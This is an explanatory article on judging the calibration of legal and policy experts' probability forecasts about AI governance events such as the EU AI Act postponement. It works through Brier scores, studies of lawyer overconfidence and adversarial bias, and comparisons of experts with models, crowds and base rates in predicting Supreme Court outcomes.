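# Getting Calibrated Probabilities from Legal and Policy Experts on AI Governance Events

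## What does it mean for an expert's probability to be calibrated?

Governments, companies and researchers regularly ask lawyers and policy analysts to predict what institutions will do about artificial intelligence, such as whether a legislature will pass a bill or a judge will block one. Some of these experts answer with a probability. An expert's probabilities are calibrated if about 70% of the events to which the expert gives 70% occur, and likewise for other probabilities. The idea has a long history in weather forecasting. Weather forecasters learn every day whether it rained, but experts on law and politics may wait a year to learn whether an event occurred.

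The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, was due to impose its duties for "high-risk" systems, which include some software used in employment, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving that date to 2 December 2027. In early 2026, many companies faced the question of whether the postponement would become law before 2 August.

If an expert says a postponement is "likely", one client will take that to mean 55% and another 90%. A figure such as "70%" avoids this ambiguity, which can change what a client does. Suppose preparing for the old deadline costs €1 million, which a postponement would waste, and being caught unprepared costs €5 million. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of the old deadline standing is above 20%. The client should therefore prepare if the chance of postponement is 70% and wait if it is 90%, but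 an expert could call either one "likely".

A reasoned legal memo is a third kind of answer. After talks between the EU institutions ended without agreement on 28 April 2026, Angene (2026) explained in *The Digital AI Omnibus*, a note for the law firm DLA Piper, that the original duties would apply as written unless the EU formally adopted the change before 2 August. Angene advised organisations using AI in employment to keep preparing. This is correct and useful, but it leaves out how probable adoption was.

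Other published answers came closer to a forecast but used words instead of numbers. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* said it was uncertain whether the changes would be adopted in time. Once negotiators had a provisional deal, the law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act*, did not "anticipate any material changes or issues". The European Parliament approved the changes in mid-June, and according to the law firm Cooley the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Simmons & Simmons were right, but nobody can work out how accurate their forecast was, because their sentence fits a belief of 80% as well as one of 99%.

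### The events and the experts

An AI governance event is a dated, checkable act of an institution concerning AI, such as changing a legal deadline or enacting a statute. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* asked forecasters whether Congress would pass a binding AI law before 1 January 2026. After a legislature passes a bill, it still goes to an executive to be signed or vetoed. Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, concerned a bill that both chambers in New York had passed months earlier but that had still not reached the governor. At one point the site's crowd put the bill's chance of becoming law by early February 2026 at 58.8%, up almost 28 points in a day.

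The remaining events come from courts and enforcers. In September 2026 a federal court in Minnesota refused to suspend a state ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images. xAI had challenged the ban on free speech grounds, but the court relied mainly on the company's three-month delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Someone forecasting that ruling needed a view on the timing as well as on the First Amendment. Florida's consumer-protection suit against OpenAI is an example of an enforcement action. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reported a procedural ruling in that suit that could also have been forecast.

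The experts asked about such events have different jobs. Litigators argue cases and advise clients on whether to settle them. Legal academics and policy lawyers work out what the law permits, regulators know how an agency picks its targets, and think-tank analysts follow bills and the politics around them. None of these jobs requires stating a probability, and much of what these experts write is not meant as a forecast. For example, CFR's *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* stated that the EU's high-risk requirements "take full effect in August", which accurately described the law at the time but turned out to be wrong as a prediction.

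Even when a legal memo makes a prediction, it can be hard to turn that prediction into a probability. In November 2025 a draft presidential order leaked that would have set up a federal task force to sue states over their AI laws. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, examined an argument the task force was expected to make, that these laws burden interstate commerce so heavily that they violate the US Constitution. Bullock thought this challenge "unlikely to succeed in court". Under a 2023 Supreme Court decision about pork, state laws are generally safe from it unless they purposefully discriminate against out-of-state businesses, and the AI laws in question mostly do not. Yet Bullock also thought it "entirely possible" that the task force would bring down one or more state laws this way. The two statements are consistent because the second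 covers every AI law that any state might pass, but a reader could reasonably take the first to mean 3% or 30%. Bullock declined to guess, after a single day's analysis, whether the government could lawfully withhold broadband grants from states with AI laws.

### The Brier score

Once experts do give numbers, somebody has to mark them. The usual tool is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write q for the probability an expert states and o for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Over N events,

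Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (q − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. An expert who always gives 100% to the correct answer scores 0, one who always gives 100% to the wrong answer scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version added the errors on "yes" and "no" together, so some publications report scores twice as large.) Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An expert who gave the EU postponement a 70% chance scores 0.09 on that question, and would have scored 0.49 had it failed. At 95%, those scores would be 0.0025 and 0.9025.

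The score also gives the expert no reason to shade the truth. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recalls Brier's own remark that forecasters could not "game" it, and the proof takes two lines. An expert who believes the probability is p but states q expects to score

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p. An expert who believes 70% and says so has an expected score of 0.21. Rounding up to 90% to sound decisive, or down to 50% to sound prudent, raises it to 0.25. If the penalty were instead the distance between q and the outcome, the same expert would do best by saying 100%, for an expected penalty of 0.30 against 0.42 for the honest answer. Statisticians call a score "strictly proper" if only the honest answer minimises its expected value. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) gives the logarithmic score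 as another example.

The guarantee holds only if the expert cares solely about the expected score. A lawyer hoping to win a client, or an analyst hoping to be quoted, may gain more by saying 90% than by giving the lower probability they believe.

### Splitting the score

A single figure can hide two very different faults. An expert may use numbers that are too high or too low, or may be unable to tell the events that will happen from the ones that will not. The ability to tell them apart, by giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, is called discrimination. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, traces the method for separating the two back to work on weather forecasts in the 1960s and 1970s:

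Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To compute the terms, group together all the events to which the expert gave the same probability. A group has n events, a stated probability q and a frequency f, the share of its events that happened. Write b for the share that happened across the whole set. Then

calibration error = (1/N) × Σ n(q − f)²

discrimination = (1/N) × Σ n(f − b)²

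uncertainty = b(1 − b)

with the sums running over the groups. Calibration error measures how far the stated numbers lie from the frequencies. Discrimination carries a minus sign because it improves the score. Uncertainty belongs to the events rather than to the expert, and it is largest when half of them happen.

Suppose an expert gives 80% to each of ten AI bills, and five pass. The squared error is 0.04 for each bill that passes and 0.64 for each that fails, for a total of 3.4, or 0.34 per bill. This score equals calibration error minus discrimination plus uncertainty. The calibration error is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09, discrimination is zero because the expert gave every bill the same probability, and uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the score is 0.09 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.34. Answering 50% for every bill would have scored 0.25, which is better because lower scores mean less error.

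A second expert gives 80% to five of the same ten bills and 20% to the other five. Four of the first five pass, as does one of the other five. The calibration error is zero and discrimination is 0.09, so the score falls to 0.16. Although both experts said "80%" about bills before the same legislature, only the second expert's 80% forecasts were useful.

The uncertainty term is also a benchmark, because it is exactly what a person would score by stating the overall frequency for every event. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful only if it scores lower than that, which means its discrimination outweighs its calibration error. This is a hard test because nobody knows the overall frequency until the events are over. The benchmark also changes with the overall frequency, so raw scores from different sets of questions do not compare well. For example,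 a score of 0.13 is good on bills that pass half the time but poor on bills that almost never pass. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) urges similar caution in comparing scores across studies.

### Why counting correct calls is not enough

People often judge an expert by the percentage of calls that came out right. This measure counts any probability above 50% as a "yes" and ignores how high it was. Suppose the government wins seven of ten rulings, and one expert gave it a 70% chance each time while another gave it 99%. Both experts made seven correct calls, but the first was perfectly calibrated because the government won 70% of the time. The first expert's Brier score is 0.21 and the second's is 0.29, where lower is better. A client who relied on the 99% forecasts would have been wrong three times in ten.

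Percent correct also gives a high score to anyone who predicts that rare things will not happen. Suppose a governor vetoes 15 of every 100 bills. A person who says "no veto" every time is right 85% of the time without knowing anything about the bills. Real questions have this problem too. The crowd's final forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about a federal AI law was 1%. No such law came, and the resulting score of 0.0001 is close to perfect. But that was the last forecast before the question closed, when Congress had little time left to act.

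An expert can be calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely. A person who gives each of those 100 bills a 15% chance of a veto is calibrated if 15 vetoes follow, but these forecasts don't distinguish the bills in danger from the rest. That 15% is a base rate, the frequency of such events in the past, and it can be hard to choose which past cases to calculate it from. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) points out that repeating the overall frequency is the only way to be perfectly calibrated with no discrimination at all. The base rate is a reasonable starting point, and many confident experts would score better if they used it, but it doesn't justify paying an expert.

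Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. If events that a lawyer rated 80% likely have happened 50% of the time over a long record, the client can read the lawyer's 80% as 50%. Statisticians call this recalibration, and a crude version can do harm. Resin tested several methods on software that sorts images into categories, which is far from legal work, though the arithmetic is the same. One method grouped the software's probabilities into bins and replaced each with the frequency observed in its bin. On a task with ten categories, this cut the average calibration error to about a seventh, but it also blurred distinctions that the software had been making correctly, and the share of images it got wrong rose from 4.9% to 11%. On a task with a hundred categories, that share rose from 22.5% to 51.7%. Judged by calibration error alone, this method would still have looked the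 best. A gentler method, which kept the probabilities in their original order and smoothed the result, lowered calibration error without losing any discrimination.

One event can't show whether an expert is calibrated, and even ten provide little evidence. A perfectly calibrated expert who says 80% ten times will, by chance, see seven or fewer of the events happen about a third of the time. Five or fewer would be stronger evidence of miscalibration, since a calibrated expert would see that only about 3% of the time. Lu cites a calculation in which a forecaster whose probabilities contained considerable random noise still beat a perfect forecaster 24% of the time over 50 questions. Few lawyers or policy analysts have written down 50 dated probabilities about anything, let alone about AI.

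Experts are often measured against two sources of probabilities that do have long written records. One is superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments where hundreds of participants may answer the same questions with set dates. They are mostly chosen for their scores rather than their subject knowledge. Lu notes that the word is a registered trademark of Good Judgment Inc.

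A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price can be read as the event's probability. In April 2026, Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, a page that displays prices from the exchange Polymarket, showed a contract on that question at 27 cents, or 27%. Only about $12,500 of orders backed the price, and the page carried a warning that small trades could move it.

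## How well do lawyers predict the outcomes of their own cases?

Litigators get more practice at prediction than most experts on law and policy. They judge a case's chances when they take it on, when the other side offers a settlement and when a trial approaches, and these judgments can be checked once the case ends. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to each pick a case they expected to go to trial within six to twelve months. Each lawyer named a minimum goal, such as an acquittal or a sum in damages, and gave the probability of doing at least that well. The researchers telephoned after the case ended to ask about the outcome.

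In 32% of cases the outcome matched the goal, in 24% it was better and in 44% it was worse. The success rate was 56.8% before rounding, and the average stated probability was 64.3%. A gap of seven or eight points looks modest, but it averages over errors in both directions:

| Stated probability | Lawyers | Share who met their goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0–45% (average 27%) | 65 | 48% |
| 46–55% | 97 | about 50% |
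| 56–65% | 65 | about 53% |
| 66–75% | 119 | about 59% |
| 76–85% | 80 | about 57% |
| 86–100% | 55 | 70% |

The 70% figure comes from a UC Irvine press release, *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from the paper's significance tests.

Lawyers who were nearly certain of success failed three times in ten. The most confident lawyers succeeded more often than the least confident, but the lawyers' estimates only weakly distinguished successes from failures. These rates imply a Brier score of roughly 0.26, which is no better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

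Wishful thinking can't fully explain the errors, because the lawyers in the top row of the table were much too pessimistic. Random noise in people's estimates would produce errors at both ends, since the highest estimates tend to be ones that noise has pushed up and the lowest tend to be ones it has pushed down. The lawyers therefore seem to have been too optimistic overall, by about seven points, and also to have tended to give numbers more extreme than their knowledge justified.

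Elizabeth Loftus and Willem Wagenaar had already found overconfidence among criminal defence lawyers in 1988, using similar questions at training seminars, and in a second sample of lawyers defending civil suits. In the larger study, most of the excess optimism came from lawyers for civil plaintiffs, who gave themselves a 65% chance of success but succeeded 52% of the time. Lawyers defending civil suits gave the same estimate and succeeded 63% of the time. Prosecutors and criminal defence lawyers each overestimated their success rate by about six percentage points.

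### Experience and feedback

Lawyers with more years of practice were no better calibrated. Those with up to ten years' experience gave an average chance of success of 65% and succeeded 57% of the time, while those with more experience gave 63% and succeeded 55% of the time. Senior lawyers may take harder cases, and years in practice is a crude measure of how many similar cases someone has seen. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite a Dutch study of criminal lawyers by Marijke Malsch, which also found no benefit from years of practice but found that specialists were better calibrated than generalists.

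Lawyers may learn so little from experience partly because they lose track of their original goals. In the follow-up call, the researchers asked whether the lawyers had achieved their minimum goal, without reminding them what it was. 66% said yes, but only 57% had met the goal they originally stated. Two thirds of the lawyers who had fallen short said they were pleased with the result. Because the 66% success rate they reported was close to the 64% they had predicted, the lawyers would see no reason to change how they predict.

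Women predicted slightly better than men. Both groups put their chances of meeting their goals at about 65% on average, but women met them 64% of the time and men 55%, a difference that could be due to chance. Women were overconfident only when their estimates were above 75%, while men's overconfidence began in the 66–75% range. Malsch had also found women better calibrated. But only 99 of the American lawyers were women, and they had practiced for about half as many years as the men, so their cases may also have differed.

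The researchers also tested a way to improve the lawyers' calibration. Psychologists had found that people become more realistic about their answers to general-knowledge questions if they first think of arguments against them. So the researchers asked 212 of the lawyers to say why they might miss their goal before giving a probability, and did not ask the other 269. Both groups' estimates averaged 64.3%, and the groups were about equally overconfident when they gave estimates above 60%. The exercise may have helped at the lowest probabilities, where lawyers who had thought of reasons were well calibrated and the others were too pessimistic, but that comparison rests on 65 people.

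Eighteen lawyers declined to give any reason why they might fail. Most of the others first cited the facts of the case or an unpredictable judge or jury. Only 3% first cited the skill or preparation of the lawyers on either side.

### Rejected settlement offers

Researchers can check lawyers' judgement without asking for a probability by comparing rejected settlement offers with the eventual results. If a plaintiff turns down $100,000 and then wins $20,000 at trial, someone seems to have overrated the case. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) made this comparison for 2,054 civil cases in California that went to trial or arbitration after settlement talks failed. It counted a "decision error" whenever a party did no better than the offer it had rejected.

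Plaintiffs made this error in 61.2% of cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants made it in only 24.3%, but their errors cost $1.14 million on average. In the other 14.5% of cases the award fell between the two sides' final positions, so neither had erred. Three earlier studies of Californian cases found similar rates, from 56% to 65% for plaintiffs and from 23% to 26% for defendants.

Error rates varied more with the type of case than with the lawyer's background. Plaintiffs erred in 81% of medical malpractice cases and 44% of contract cases. The lawyer's experience, law school and firm size did not predict errors well enough to be included in the final statistical model.

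Having money at stake doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence. Kiser and colleagues cite an unpublished 1998 analysis by Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and Loftus of lawyers on contingency fees, who are paid only if the client wins. These lawyers were as confident as the other lawyers but won 42% of their cases, compared with 56% overall.

Lawyers can estimate probabilities accurately and still have a high error rate. Suppose a plaintiff with a 30% chance of winning $1 million refuses an offer of $100,000. Refusing is worth $300,000 on average before legal costs, yet it counts as an error seven times in ten. The real cases were somewhat similar. Averaged across all of them, plaintiffs rejected offers of about $112,000 and won about $536,000, while defendants rejected demands of about $667,000, so both sides came out ahead on average before legal costs. A few very large awards drive these averages.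 Still, the 61% figure does not mean that plaintiffs' lawyers misjudged the odds in 61% of cases. The client, not the lawyer, also has the final say on whether to settle.

### Does taking a side cause the bias?

The evidence so far doesn't show that representing a client makes a lawyer overconfident, because the overconfidence could come first. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, point out that lawyers often choose their field, their side within it, their firm and their clients. Someone who thinks employers usually treat staff badly may choose to represent employees, and a lawyer who overrates a case is more likely to accept it. These lawyers would be overconfident even if advocacy had no effect on their judgement.

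If a coin toss decides who argues for which side, the two groups should start with the same opinions on average, so a systematic difference afterwards must come from the role. Nobody needs to know the right answer to detect an error. Spamann (2020) explains in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that a case has only one true probability, so if the two groups differ, at least one of them is wrong.

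George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues ran the first of these experiments on legal disputes in the 1990s. They had students, including law students, play one of the parties in a factual dispute. After half an hour's preparation, the students tended to overrate their own side, and bargaining between them broke down as a result. Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner replicated the finding in 2019. It may not apply to lawyers, though, because the students were playing the parties, and law schools train lawyers to see how a legal argument could go either way.

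Eigen and Listokin surveyed students who had argued in moot court contests, which are mock appeals, at four American law schools. The students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured the side they had been randomly assigned. Half had spent more than 30 hours on the case, but according to Baratz's *Attorneys Beware* (2013), those who spent longer were no more biased. The overconfident students also got lower marks for advocacy from their writing instructors, which counts against the idea that believing in a case helps a lawyer argue it.

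Spamann found that the bias appears much sooner than that. Over six semesters, 391 students in a corporate law course argued a real insider-trading case in groups of three, with one student for the government, one for the defendant and one as a Supreme Court justice. In most semesters they learned their roles in class, read for 15 to 30 minutes and argued for ten. Afterwards, half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of the justices and 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. In the one semester when students learned their roles five days ahead, the gap between the two sides was about the same.

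That 30-point gap is a difference in the share of students who predicted a government win, so it doesn't mean that each student's probability moved by 30 points. Spamann notes that the role might have swayed three students in ten and left the rest unaffected. Men and women showed similar bias, as they had in the moot courts, which is another reason to give little weight to the sex difference among practising lawyers.

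In two semesters, Spamann also showed half the students a message reminding them that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points with the message and 31 without it. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but the message clearly didn't remove the bias.

In a 1997 experiment by Babcock and colleagues, writing down the weaknesses of one's own case removed the bias, but almost the same exercise failed with the 212 practising lawyers. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that people resist such correction more when the case is really theirs. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving lawyers the same exercise for their own cases and for cases that aren't theirs.

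The students gave their predictions anonymously and had no client to impress, so the desire to attract clients does not fully explain the bias. Loftus and Wagenaar wrote that practising lawyers also "need to feel and display overconfidence in order to attract clients".

### Problems with scoring lawyers on their own cases

The experiments show that taking a side can bias a prediction, but they can't show how much of the practising lawyers' error this explains. Those lawyers chose the goals they were forecasting, and part of what looks like overconfidence may come from that choice. A cautious lawyer could name an easy goal and an ambitious one a hard goal, so two forecasts of 70% might concern quite different achievements. Some lawyers may also have named a result they had promised the client or were holding out for in negotiations.

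Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues note that lawyers, unlike weather forecasters, can influence the outcomes they predict. Only 31% of the cases went to trial, while 59% settled and the rest ended in other ways, such as dismissal. Most of the forecasts were therefore partly about what the lawyer and client would agree to accept. It is hard to say how this affects the results overall. The option to settle gives a lawyer another way to reach a modest goal, but a sense of control can make people overconfident.

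Then there is the question of which disputes reach trial at all. Suppose a win is worth J to the plaintiff, and a trial costs each side c. The plaintiff puts the chance of winning at p and the defendant puts it at d. The plaintiff will accept any settlement above pJ − c, and the defendant will pay anything up to dJ + c. They can therefore make a deal unless

p − d > 2c/J

With $100,000 at stake and trial costs of $15,000 for each side, the case goes to trial only if the plaintiff puts its chance of winning more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant does. If lawyers' estimates are right on average but too high or too low in particular cases, the two sides settle when their estimates are close and go to trial when both err far enough in their own favour. Someone who studied only trials would therefore find overconfident lawyers on both sides, even though lawyers as a whole had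 no bias.

In their 1984 theory of this selection, George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes left for trial are mostly close ones, so plaintiffs should win about half of them and the two sides should make mistakes equally often. The Californian cases don't fit this. Plaintiffs made errors far more often than defendants, and they won only 19.5% of malpractice cases but 63% of contract cases. Priest and Klein assumed that both sides have equally large stakes and predict equally well, and one or both assumptions must often be false. But selection can exaggerate lawyers' errors even if it doesn't produce an even split.

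This problem affects the study by Kiser and colleagues most, because every case they counted had failed to settle. It affects Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' results less because they included cases that settled later, though the lawyers had picked disputes that were still heading for trial when the survey began. Their analysis also excluded 331 of the 859 lawyers who made a prediction, because those lawyers' trials had been delayed past the end of the study. If lawyers in delayed cases were less likely to achieve their goals, the true success rate was lower than 57%.

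### From a lawsuit to a bill

All of this evidence comes from litigation and classrooms, not from AI governance events. Still, an advocate working on an AI bill resembles a litigator in some ways. If ten minutes of arguing can bias students who have no stake in a case, months of arguing over a bill could well bias an advocate. Supporters would then give probabilities that are too high, and opponents would give ones that are too low. Advocates also choose their causes much as lawyers choose their clients, so some will be working on a bill because they already overrated its chances. Someone who wants a forecast could ask advocates on both sides, or a person with no stake in the bill. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also recommend that lawyers get outside opinions.

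Policy advocates may also learn little from their results. In *Biased self-perception in an elite epistemic community*, Lyons, McKay and Reifler reanalysed interviews in which 776 American lobbyists said how far they had achieved their objectives on particular proposals. When the outcome they wanted had not come about, lobbyists still claimed in 32% of their answers to have achieved most or all of their objectives. Some of these claims may have been fair, since a lobbyist can succeed in weakening a bill that still passes. But lobbyists who earned more, lived around Washington or had worked in Congress rated their success more highly, though their actual outcomes did not justify it. These judgements about past results show that advocates may misread their own record, but they don't measure how well advocates forecast.

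The size of the lawyers' error doesn't carry over to advocates' forecasts about bills. The lawyers met their goals more often than not, and many bills have much poorer prospects. Advocates also have less control than litigators, because they can't enact a bill the way a lawyer and client can end a case by accepting an offer. But forecasting whether a bill will become law by a given date avoids the problem with minimum goals, as long as the advocate answers that question and not the vaguer one of whether the campaign will succeed.

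A client also can't correct every advocate's estimate by subtracting seven points, because an opponent's estimate may need to go up. The direction of the correction may also depend on who employs the advocate. Lyons and colleagues found that lobbyists for public interest groups rated their success lower than other lobbyists did after similar outcomes. If they are also too pessimistic about future outcomes, which none of these studies tested, a standard discount would make their forecasts worse.

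## How well do legal experts predict courts, compared with models, crowds and markets?

Litigators' errors in forecasting their own cases don't show how well lawyers predict cases in which they have no stake. Forecasts of US Supreme Court decisions are a better test. The Court decides several dozen cases each year, and in most of them it either affirms (upholds) or reverses the lower court's decision. Researchers have compared predictions by law professors, journalists and hobbyists with those of statistical models. Nearly all of these studies collected yes/no predictions rather than probabilities, so they measure how often people are right but not whether they are calibrated.

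### The Supreme Court Forecasting Project

In 2002 two political scientists and two law professors set out to predict every case the Supreme Court would hear in the term starting that October, using a panel of experts and a statistical model. They posted both sets of forecasts on a website before oral argument, when the justices question each side's lawyers. Martin, Quinn and colleagues explain in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* that they looked for experts much as a client would, by reading people's work, checking their experience and asking knowledgeable colleagues for names. The 83 volunteers were 71 academics and 12 appellate attorneys. Thirty-eight of the 83 had clerked for a Supreme Court justice.

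The organisers matched experts to cases by specialty. According to the Supreme Court Forecasting Project's website, three experts would predict each case, and nobody would take more than three cases. The experts received the lower court's opinion and references to the parties' written arguments. They could consult any other source, but they did not discuss their predictions with each other. They answered "affirm" or "reverse" for the Court as a whole and for each justice, with no way to show how confident they were.

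The organisers wanted to know how accurate the panel was as a group, so they kept individual predictions confidential. Any comparison between the professors and the attorneys would be rough anyway, because the 12 attorneys had at most three cases each and so made no more than 36 predictions.

The statistical model used only six facts about each case: the regional appeals court it came from, the area of law, the type of party appealing, the type of party on the other side, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the appealing party argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional. Martin and colleagues chose these facts because they were available before oral argument and could plausibly matter, rather than deriving them from a theory.

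The model consisted of eleven classification trees, built from all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. A classification tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction. One tree predicted whether the Court would reach a unanimous liberal decision, and another did the same for a unanimous conservative one. If exactly one of these two trees predicted unanimity, that prediction was the forecast. Otherwise the model used the other nine trees, one for each justice, and added up the predicted votes. Some justices' trees also used the predicted votes of other justices.

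The first question in the tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor was whether the lower court had ruled in a liberal direction. If it had, the tree predicted that she would vote to reverse. That term the Court heard challenges to two affirmative action policies, one for law school admissions and one for undergraduates. The features used by the model were identical in the two cases, so it had to predict the same vote in both. O'Connor voted to uphold the law school's policy but not the undergraduate one, so the model got one vote right and one wrong.

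The model correctly predicted the outcomes of 51 of the 68 cases (75%). The experts made 171 predictions about the same cases and got 101 right (59.1%). But the experts predicted 67.9% of individual justices' votes correctly, compared with the model's 66.7%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

The experts could predict votes well but case outcomes badly because a single vote decides a close case. Someone who predicts eight of the nine votes correctly will still get a 5–4 case wrong if the ninth was in the majority. The experts predicted the most liberal and most conservative justices best and O'Connor worst. O'Connor was in the majority in more than three quarters of the 5–4 decisions in the nine justices' decade together (Jackson and Vignarajah 2004, *Nine Justices, Ten Years*). The model was significantly better than the experts at predicting O'Connor and two other conservatives, Anthony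 Kennedy and William Rehnquist.

The results also varied by area of law. The experts did significantly better than the model on eight cases about judicial power, which mostly raised technical questions of procedure. One of these cases was about whether a defendant could move a lawsuit from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm 9–0, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. The experts also predicted votes better in five cases about federalism. Epstein notes in *Introduction to the Symposium* that the model did particularly well on civil rights and criminal procedure, which had 14 cases each.

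Lawyers may be better at predicting procedural rulings, but eight Supreme Court cases from one term are weak evidence for that. If they are better, it would help with some AI cases. For example, the Minnesota court that refused to suspend the state's ban on fake nude images relied heavily on how long xAI had waited to sue.

Martin and colleagues also asked the experts what had influenced their predictions. Two thirds of the responses rated the justices' policy preferences as important. But large majorities considered it unimportant which appeals court a case came from and who the two parties were, which are three of the six facts the model used.

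### What predicting reversal every time would have scored

The justices choose most of their cases, and they often take one because they suspect the lower court made a mistake. Someone who knows nothing about a case can therefore do well by predicting a reversal.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Granted & Noted List* (2003) gives the result of every case from the 2002 term. Martin and colleagues left out eight of the 76 argued cases, mostly because the Court dismissed them, split evenly, or reached a result too ambiguous to classify. They counted a case as reversed if the Court reversed any part of the lower court's decision or vacated it (cancelled it, usually sending the case back). Applying these rules to the list gives 49 reversals and 19 affirmances in the remaining 68 cases, so always predicting reversal would have been right 72.1% of the time.

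In the Project, the model beat the simplest possible rule by two cases, which could easily be luck, while the experts fell 13 percentage points short of that rule. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model was good, and better evidence that the experts gave too little weight to the base rate.

The comparison with always predicting "reverse" also shows that the experts did badly when they predicted that the Court would affirm. An "affirm" prediction does better than that rule if the Court affirms and worse if it reverses. The model's "affirm" predictions were right two more times than they were wrong. If the experts' 171 predictions were spread evenly over the cases, always answering "reverse" would have got about 123 right, compared with the experts' 101. In that case, their "affirm" predictions were wrong about 22 more times than they were right. The experts presumably had good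 reasons to expect particular lower court decisions to survive, but those reasons did not identify the ones that did.

The experts could have known the base rate in advance. Jackson and Vignarajah's figures show that the Court reversed or vacated between 74% and 85% of the cases it chose to hear in each of the eight previous terms. Someone who gave every case in the 2002 term an 80% chance of reversal, about the average for those terms, would have had a Brier score of 0.21. If we treat each yes/no call as a 100% confident forecast, the model scores 0.25 and the experts score 0.41. This is unfair to the experts, who were never asked how sure they were. Still, it shows that a base-rate forecast can score better than confident calls that are right slightly more often.

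The model's lead over the experts is less certain than the headline result suggests. If the majority view among each case's experts counts as one prediction, the panel was right in 40 cases, wrong in 21 and tied in seven. Leaving out the ties raises the experts' success rate to 65.6%, and the model's lead is then no longer statistically clear. A bug in the code made the model's forecasts wrong when the researchers first posted them, so its 75% success rate appears to describe corrected forecasts. The experts' result also comes from a single term. According to WashU's *Supreme Court decisions predicted by online computer program*, the organisers did not assemble a panel for the following term because finding experts and gathering their predictions was too costly and complex.

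The reversal rate depends on which cases and years a forecaster counts. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) gives a rate of 63% over 35 recent terms. This is well below Jackson and Vignarajah's figures, which use different counting rules and cover fewer years. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) covers about 28,000 decisions from 1816 to 2015, and the Court affirmed in 60% of them.

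These figures describe cases that the justices selected from thousands of requests, so none of them is a base rate for AI governance events. There's no reason to expect the challenger to win 72% of the time when a trial judge, who hasn't selected the case, decides whether to suspend a state AI law.

In the same study of two centuries of decisions, Katz and colleagues built a successor to the 2002 model, which worked only for one group of nine justices and couldn't be used once new ones joined the Court. They used a random forest, which builds many classification trees from different random parts of the data and averages their predictions. They retrained it for each term using only earlier cases. It predicted 70.2% of outcomes and 71.9% of individual votes correctly. Over the most recent century, it beat a simple rule by nearly 5%, even though the researchers had chosen that rule in hindsight.

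### Crowds

In 2009 the law professor Josh Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which anyone, with or without legal qualifications, can predict how each justice will vote. Like the experts in 2002, players answer "affirm" or "reverse" without giving a probability. They earn points for each correct prediction.

In *FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog* (2011), a post on Josh Blackman's blog, Blackman and Corey Carpenter compared this crowd with one prominent expert, Tom Goldstein of the website SCOTUSblog, on the last 14 cases of a term. The crowd got 11 right (79%) and Goldstein got nine (64%), but Goldstein made no prediction in two of the cases and was right in 75% of the 12 he did predict. However, the crowd had made its predictions months earlier, while Goldstein could work out who was probably writing each remaining opinion from the ones already published. The comparison suggests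 that a crowd of mixed backgrounds can predict about as well as an expert, but 14 cases are too few to show that it is better.

Katz and colleagues had much more data for their study of crowds. It covered 425 cases from the 2011 to 2016 terms and more than 600,000 predicted votes by 7,284 players. Most players took part in only one term, and just six took part in all of them. The researchers tested 277,201 ways of turning the players' calls into a single prediction. Each method could use a player's record only up to the date of the case, as a real forecaster would have to. A few of the results show how much the choice of method matters:

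| Method | Share of cases right |
|---|---|
| Predict "reverse" every time | 64.6% |
| Follow the majority of all players | 66.4% |
| Follow the most accurate player so far | 65.7% |
| Follow the most accurate player with at least five past cases | 72.8% |
| Best of all the methods tested | 80.8% |

The majority vote of all players was barely more accurate than always predicting reversal. Following the most accurate player was no better, because a newcomer who had predicted one case correctly would have a perfect record. Considering only players who had predicted at least five cases excluded most of these lucky beginners and raised accuracy by seven percentage points.

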